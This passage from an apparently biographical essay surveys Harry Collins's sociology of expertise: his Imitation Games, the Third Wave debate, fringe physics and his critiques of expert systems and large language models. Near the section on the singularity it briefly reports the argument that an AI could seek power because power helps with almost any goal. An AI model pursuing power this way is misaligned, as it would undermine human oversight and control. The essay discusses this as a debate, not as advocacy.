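| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gap between Collins and the non-specialist physicists is more informative than his near-tie with the specialists. These physicists had physics degrees and had attended seminars on gravitational waves, yet the specialists marked them barely above the social scientists. However, the groups are tiny. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers later, and one gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins wondered if that marker had noticed something about style.

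Collins's own marking showed how the expertise fades. He was sure that the specialists had all given the wrong reason for building a detector underground, because he thought the main point was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. Physicists had accepted this view ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

Collins had been running games of this kind since the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who posed as women. His team later improved the design and found that judges of both sexes could spot the pretender more often than chance would explain. The task is still difficult, and the journalist Matthew Reisz was confident but wrong when he tried it at Cardiff University.

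From 2004 Collins and Evans used the game to study interactional expertise, starting with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. In their best design, blind people pretend to be sighted in front of sighted judges, and sighted people pretend to be blind in front of blind judges. The blind pretenders do much better. Collins thinks this is because they have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people have spent much time among the blind. Collins and Evans had expected the strong interactional hypothesis to fail for people blind from a very early age, and were surprised when it did not.

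This is better evidence than Collins's own game, because the comparison runs both ways and does not depend on one unusual person. But passing shows only that someone can say what a sighted person would say, not that they understand sight as a sighted person does.

The European grant let the team use the method abroad. Cardiff University listed partners that included universities in Palermo, Wroclaw, Budapest and Uppsala, and the team planned many repeat runs in Cardiff to find out how many games a stable result required. Collins told Jomisko that they played about 200 games in each place. The topics included sexuality and religion, and one question was whether secular people in a very religious country could pass as believers. Results like these describe groups and are weak evidence of whether any one player has interactional expertise.

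### The paper nobody would read

Expertise in a field also includes knowing what to ignore. Late in 2010 a university physicist sent Collins a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics* in which he argued that LIGO could never work, because its light travelled through a vacuum. If he was right, about a billion dollars had been wasted. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins that the paper was professionally done. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, where he calls the physicist "John Clapham", Collins reports that he sent the paper to a dozen specialists with a questionnaire and that ten replied.

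None of the ten had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two had heard of the journal. Two would ask someone else's opinion, but none would study the paper further. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo 2016) lists the respondents' reasons. They did not know the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The paper and the journal seemed to cite the same small circle of people. The paper's style was wrong, and it looked like another attack on relativity, a cause that physicists consider long dead. One respondent also said he had about 800 papers waiting on his computer, many of them good.

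Most of these reasons concern people and reputations more than physics. Collins calls the skill domain-specific discrimination, and thinks outsiders cannot get it from reading, because a paper like Clapham's looks much like any other. He had only ten replies, but says he did not need a careful sample, since every member of such a close community can speak for it. That assumes some of what he wanted to show, though the replies were alike. The physicists also knew a sociologist was watching, which should have made them more careful than usual, but they still would not read on.

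Collins uses Thabo Mbeki as an example of what can happen when an outsider relies on reading. In 1999 Mbeki, then president of South Africa, justified withholding a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. He told parliament that many scientists thought the drug dangerous, and urged members to look up the literature on the internet. Such papers existed, but by then there was almost no disagreement among specialists about using the drug in this way. Collins thinks Mbeki would have been entitled to refuse it because of its cost, or to avoid depending on Western companies, if he had said so openly and let voters judge.

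### The Third Wave

Collins had begun worrying about cases like this some years before. Much of the sociology of science seemed to suggest that scientists have no special access to the truth, which raised the question of why anyone should take their advice. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) answered that people should value scientists' advice for their expertise, meaning what they have learned from working in a field.

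Collins and Evans divided the history of the subject into three waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, scholars took the authority of science for granted and tried to explain its success. In the second, which includes SSK, they showed that scientists need more than experiments and theories to end an argument. This solved what Collins and Evans call the problem of legitimacy by giving good reasons to let more people into technical decisions. But it left a problem of extension, because nobody could say where to stop. Their programme for the Third Wave was to draw that line by asking who has expertise. Politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians could not wait for scientists to finish arguing.

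Collins and Evans hold that people without degrees can be experts. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, had studied sheep farmers in Cumbria whose land was contaminated by fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew things about sheep and hills that government scientists did not, but the scientists ignored them. Collins and Evans say that the farmers had contributory expertise, gained through experience, and that the scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from them. They object to the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone can be an expert.

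Collins and Evans use the same reasoning to deny that some other people are experts. After 1998, when the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, some parents believed they had seen the vaccine harm their child. Collins and Evans say that this experience, however painful, gave the parents no expertise on what causes autism. Wynne thought the parents were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans reply that money for research is scarce, and that there was no more evidence against MMR than against anything else.

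They expected a small paper that everyone would agree with. Instead, Collins told Fetz, the reaction was "vicious". He had published about a paper a year in *Social Studies of Science* for some thirty years, but now he could not get one accepted there, and he also stopped getting grants. He suggested that Evans and the graduate students find something else to work on, but the next day they said they would carry on.

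Three critics published replies in 2003: Sheila Jasanoff, who works on science and law; Wynne; and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy. Jasanoff argued that institutions and public disputes help decide who counts as an expert, so an analyst cannot decide this beforehand. She added that the public takes part to hold experts to account as well as to supply missing knowledge. Wynne argued that Collins and Evans took for granted which question was being asked. Officials may ask how large a risk is, while the public wants to know who chose that question and why.

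Collins told Jomisko that Rip's was a sensible academic critique and the hardest to answer. He dismissed the other two as "political bellowings", and described Jasanoff as saying only that the world was moving towards more democracy in science. That is unfair to both. The 2002 paper does respond to part of Jasanoff's case. Collins and Evans knew the objection that people can identify the experts only after a dispute is over, which they called the expert's regress, and replied that governments have to choose advisers before then.

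Collins and Evans answer Wynne by separating the technical phase of a decision from the political one. In an imaginary example in *Gravity's Shadow*, strong gravitational waves cause cancer in people who live near power lines. Collins and Evans say that this should not change physicists' minds about whether such waves exist. In their view, physicists should say more about their remaining doubts, because a mistake would now lead to deaths, and leave politicians to decide how much risk to accept. This deals well with questions that everyone agrees are technical, but it does not address Wynne's point, which was about who decides which questions are technical.

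Many readers thought that Collins had changed sides. He says he only turned to a different subject, and he has a good case, since he defines an expert as someone who has absorbed a community's tacit knowledge, whether or not that community is right. But a sociologist who says which community to consult is no longer a neutral observer of the dispute.

Collins and his colleagues have since looked for ways to tell mainstream science from the fringe without just taking the scientists' word for it. They interviewed 17 fringe physicists and went to three of their conferences. All scientists have to balance the freedom to be original against some agreement on how to proceed, but those on the fringe strongly favour individual freedom. Speakers each present their own theory, and consensus seems to them dull or suspiciously authoritarian.

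### *Why Democracies Need Science*

In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans go further and defend science for its values. Scientists are supposed to be sceptical, disinterested and open to criticism, and to trust observation over revelation. Collins and Evans argue that a society should admire these values even where they produce nothing useful. For example, they think economists who forecast inflation and unemployment deserve respect for working in this spirit, even if astrologers predict just as well. They also argue that science is good for democracy, the converse of Robert Merton's claim.

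They also propose that advisers tell governments what scientists agree on and how strongly. Ministers could still overrule the scientists, but would have to do so openly. Collins told Physics Today in 2021 that politics had made such questions urgent, because the world had entered an era of regimes "which are not benign".

If the case for science rests on how scientists behave, it matters whether they behave well. Collins told Reisz that he had no idea what a general survey of scientists would find. He guessed that 90 or 95 per cent of gravitational-wave physicists had enormous integrity, but he also gave reasons to think them unusual: they had spent decades as a beleaguered group with no glory to compete for. He accepts that it may be naive to expect the same integrity of scientists in general, but thinks people should encourage it anyway.

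## How he came to write on artificial intelligence

Collins came to artificial intelligence through the laser study. If scientists had learned to build the laser only by spending time with people who already could, rules taken from those people should not be enough to pass the skill on. In the 1980s many companies expected rules to be enough and were building expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human experts.

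### Growing crystals by rule

In 1985 Collins, R. H. Green and R. C. Draper presented a paper on expert systems as a way of passing on knowledge. It shared the award for technical merit at the British Computer Society's Expert Systems conference that December, according to Collins and Thorne's references. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) remembers "a little prize" and a little program in the programming language Prolog.

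Much of his book *Artificial Experts* (1990) is about CRYSTAL, a system that he and colleagues at Bath built to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. In a review, Richard Ennals singled out Collins's distinction between extracting rules from a craft and learning to practise it. An expert system contains only what experts can put into words, and Collins thought they could never put all their knowledge into words.

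Collins did not conclude that such systems were useless, because someone who already knows the craft can fill the gaps in the rules. The gaps do serious harm only when non-experts use the program. Ennals saw that this was bad news for companies selling expert systems. However, CRYSTAL was only one system for one craft, and a more patient interviewer might have learned more from the crystal growers.

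### Calculators, salutes and bicycles

If knowledge belongs to groups, it is puzzling that a machine, which belongs to none, can do anything clever. Collins's first answer was that people do part of the machine's work without noticing. For example, he was 69 inches tall, and a calculator multiplying this by 2.54 gives his height as 175.26 centimetres. Nobody's height is that exact, because it changes with every breath, so Collins reads the answer as 175, which he calls repairing it. He still uses the example in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins 2021), where he concludes that the calculator is in this sense worse at arithmetic than he is. Most people would probably say that the calculator is better at arithmetic, but that Collins knows better what the answer is for.

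He gave a second answer in *The Shape of Actions* (1998), written with the philosopher Martin Kusch. Some actions, such as a salute, are mimeomorphic, and anyone who repeats the movement repeats the action. Machines can take over these actions because people who perform them are already trying to behave like machines. Other actions, such as a greeting, are polimorphic, and the movements have to change with the social setting. Someone who greeted a colleague in the same words and tone five times in one day would seem to be joking or unwell.

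In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, such as the need for a short lead in the laser. Scientists keep turning it into explicit knowledge, but new work keeps producing more.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot use a written rule for it, but engineers can build a machine that balances.
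- Collective tacit knowledge is the social kind, like the sense of what other road users will put up with.

The journal of the Polanyi Society ran two review articles on the book, by a physician and a philosopher, with a response from Collins. The scheme is useful for his work on machines because it limits his claim. He has no objection in principle to a machine acquiring the first two kinds, and only the third requires it to become something like a member of society.

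### Surrender to stupid computers

By the time of *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), rule-based programs had given way to deep learning, in which a neural network adjusts itself over many examples until it recognises patterns well. Collins's main opponent in the book is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who describes the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Collins told Justin Richards, who interviewed him for the British Computer Society, that he accepted this for the sake of argument, but he added a top level consisting of the brains of everyone else in a person's social groups. He said that nobody recognises a cricket bat unless they live in a society that has cricket bats.

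Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a judge exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a person. Collins doubted that a computer would pass a good version of the test by then. He suggested asking Google Translate to put "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. "It" refers to the suitcase, so the French pronoun should be feminine, to agree with *valise*, but the program made it masculine. Such puzzles are called Winograd schemas, and by 2021 Collins was reporting that machines got about 90 per cent of them right. He thought engineers had patched the problem without solving it, and said that anyone could invent other sentences that machines would still get wrong.

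In the book and the 2021 paper he grades AI on six levels, of which the important step is from Level II to Level III. People repair the output of a Level II machine, such as a calculator or the voice assistant Siri, but the machine cannot repair theirs. A Level III machine could repair people's output as well as another person can, because it would have absorbed the surrounding culture. In 2021 Collins put deep learning at the top of Level II. He said that the program AlphaZero, which had taught itself to beat anyone at chess, would reach Level III only if it made small talk about the coronavirus before its first move. This is a fair test of whether a machine can replace a person in society, though not of how well it plays chess.

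Level V would be a society of machines with its own culture. Collins thinks this is what people really fear when they talk about the singularity, the point at which computers design ever cleverer computers and leave humans behind. He told Richards that people do not know how they manage to be so sensitive to context, so they cannot know how to build machines that would pass this ability on to the machines they build. This is a weak argument, since engineers were already training neural networks to do things that nobody could spell out. He also said that the idea that very clever beings are power-mad comes from James Bond films, and that clever computers might turn out like Tibetan monks. But people who worry about such machines usually argue that more power helps with almost any goal, so a machine could seek power without lusting after it. In 2021 Collins himself thought it sensible not to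 try to build Level V, just in case.

Collins emphasises the danger that people will hand over decisions to stupid computers. In one of his examples, an airline's computer treated Harry Collins and Harold Collins as different people, so he had to buy another ticket. The 2024 paper gives a much more serious example, the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted innocent people who ran local post offices because faulty accounting software showed money missing. The scandal is good evidence for Collins's view because the software was neither new nor clever.

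Collins's book persuaded Chris Timms (2018) that human-like AI was distant, but in *Computer says*, his review for *The Psychologist*, he called its sociology "parochial". He objected that the book left out evolution and motivation and that "intelligence" was not in the index. He also thought it meaningless to call a computer stupid. He thought the real danger was the power that computers give to people in large organisations.

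Seth Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed a sociologist's view of AI but thought Collins knew too little about the techniques. He complained that the book doesn't discuss the surrender in its subtitle in any depth, and that Collins ignores what psychologists have learned about why people defer to machines. He also thought Collins was wrong to advise making AI more like gravitational-wave physics, because AI researchers already paid too little attention to ethics. Baum had some reason to worry, since Collins had told Richards that many people who are obsessed with ethics "are scoundrels", though he accepted that some oversight was necessary.

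Baum also doubted whether a machine has to live among people. About ten years earlier, he had asked specialists in general-purpose AI whether it would need a body, real or virtual. Most thought that text or voice would probably be enough, and he suspected that they were right. They seem to have been right about fluency, at least, since large language models (LLMs) learned to write fluently from text.

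### A child's upbringing

Collins accepts much of this in the 2024 paper. Expert systems had only the rules programmers gave them, which went out of date as society changed. LLMs learn from what people write, so they pick up a society's language more as its members do. He considers their success a success for the sociology of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study in the University of Gothenburg's archive, concludes that progress in games and self-driving cars had "severely affected" his theory, partly because he resists the idea that a machine could absorb anything like human social experience. The study is hard to reconcile with his interview with Richards, in which he said that the way forward was to build social machines.

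He now thinks the difference lies in how the learning starts. In his fractal model of society, groups sit inside larger groups like the florets of a cauliflower. The top level is what almost everyone in a society learns, including its language, its moral code and what counts as dirty. Plumbers and scientists are groups lower down, and gravitational-wave physicists are a small group within the scientists. People join a group at any level by absorbing its tacit knowledge. People who wear shoelaces are not a group in this sense, because they share no tacit knowledge and anyone could pass as one by lying.

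Children start learning at home, among a few people they trust. Collins speculates that parents who always call a rattle a rattle are teaching the child that some things are true, and that a moral sense grows from this. An LLM has no such stage. It starts with written text, which children learn to read only at school, and that text includes all kinds of opinions from the internet. Companies then pay people, whom Collins compares to parents who turn up late, to mark its answers as good or bad. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist, two were other people's books with altered titles, and a fourth had the wrong date and a mistake in its title.

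Collins's account would explain why a model can be both fluent and unreliable. But a simpler explanation would also work: its training rewarded likely sentences, and nobody had made it check them. Collins's account depends heavily on his guess about rattles.

Before the paper was published, an anonymous referee called it outdated because a newer ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins replied in a second part of the paper that the referee should explain how the makers had fixed the problem, because a list of real titles might prevent invented books without removing the tendency to invent them. If the makers had found a deeper fix, he would want to know about it, and his argument would have shown people where to look. He thinks critics should say that machines will never do something, because everyone learns when the critics are proved wrong.

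He also admitted that he would have no hope of passing an Imitation Game about AI, though he had passed one about gravitational waves. By his own standard, he lacks interactional expertise in the field. He answers that he is an expert on human knowledge, which is what AI is trying to copy. That expertise qualifies him to say how people become fluent, but it is less useful for judging what other ways of becoming fluent might work. Before LLMs, few people would have guessed that reading alone could produce so much fluency.

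He ends the first part of the paper with a danger he finds "far more terrifying than the singularity", which is that people will gradually take on the values of the machines, or of whoever controls them. This is close to what Timms had called the real danger.

### The goat after the apocalypse

In 2026 Collins and Simon Thorne argued that LLMs seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing more for them to learn from. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors instead of boxes, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions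 of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had put the answer in by hand.

So they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 LLMs whether a contestant should switch in a Monty Hall game played by survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 answered yes, and none of the answers took into account that a goat might now be worth more than a car. They also asked 14 people and discarded four replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they argued about the original puzzle. The other ten people all considered the goat's value, and one wrote that it was about context.

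The contrast is striking, but the people and the models did not get the same test. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which probably made them look for what had changed. The models got only the question. The game's name also implies that the contestant wants the car. The 20 models were not very independent of one another either, since ten were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini. The people were better at noticing the goat but worse at the probabilities, and at least two put the odds at 50:50.

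Collins and Thorne expected models to pass within a year or two, once people had discussed the puzzle. Their explanation is hard to refute because both a model's failure and a later model's success support it. A better test would give each generation of models new, unpublished puzzles, with the same instructions for people and machines. If Collins and Thorne are right, new models should do no better on these than old ones did.

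Collins and Thorne report one result that already counts against them. Collins made up a version of the puzzle in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. Nobody is likely to have written about that version before, yet ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". They also accept that better design and training can improve a model, which weakens their conclusion that the intelligence is in the humans.

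They have better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model can give the usual answer to a very familiar puzzle even when the wording has changed. GPT-4o gave a 50 per cent chance of finding a cat alive in a box with a nuclear isotope, although the question said the cat was dead when it went in. The likely cause is how much people have written about Schrödinger's cat, which is alive at the start of the original thought experiment. Collins, Thorne, Robert Evans and Paul Newbury have since sorted such failures into 13 kinds in *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), and trace them all to where the models get their information.

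### Frontier science and mathematics

Collins and Thorne apply the same argument to science. New ideas start in conversation among small groups of specialists, and LLMs learn from what people write down later. The gravitational-wave physicists who set aside the fringe paper Collins sent them relied on judgements they had mostly picked up from one another. A model that could follow speech might sit in on such a group, as Collins did, though he and Thorne think it would still lack a general training in physics. They would welcome the attempt, partly because it would allow experiments on socialisation that would be unethical on children.

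In September 2026 Collins put the claim more strongly in an article titled *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Scientists at the frontier have to find words for things nobody expected, and he thinks they can do this only as members of a community. He gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust.

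He makes a large exception for closed problems, where everyone agrees on the data or the rules. These include chess, mathematical problems and what he calls hypernormal science, in which researchers have settled their methods and assumptions so completely that progress means solving set puzzles. His example is molecular biology, where AI's predictions of how proteins fold led to a Nobel Prize. At the other extreme are questions such as when to impose a Covid lockdown, which depend on what people will put up with. Collins and Thorne find it very hard to see how computers could contribute there.

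Most of the AI results people were discussing in the autumn of 2026 fall inside the exception. Models were proving one mathematical conjecture after another, and a few days before the article appeared, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Collins can accept these results, but mathematics fits the exception less neatly than chess does. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, but mathematicians often need a new concept to find one, and they have to agree that the concept is worth having. If they adopted a concept that a model had introduced, the claim in his title would be false even in a field he exempts.

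*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (James Evans, 2026) gives his view some support for the sciences outside the exception. In the study, 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields with competing approaches and changing theories, as Collins would expect. Without prompting, none of them produced the idea that an effect might not exist, which human researchers suggest more readily. But the scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so they may have marked down some of the more original ones. Models trained to reason before answering also produced a wider range of ideas than other models did. Collins and Thorne's account gives little weight to improvements like this, which come from how people build the models.
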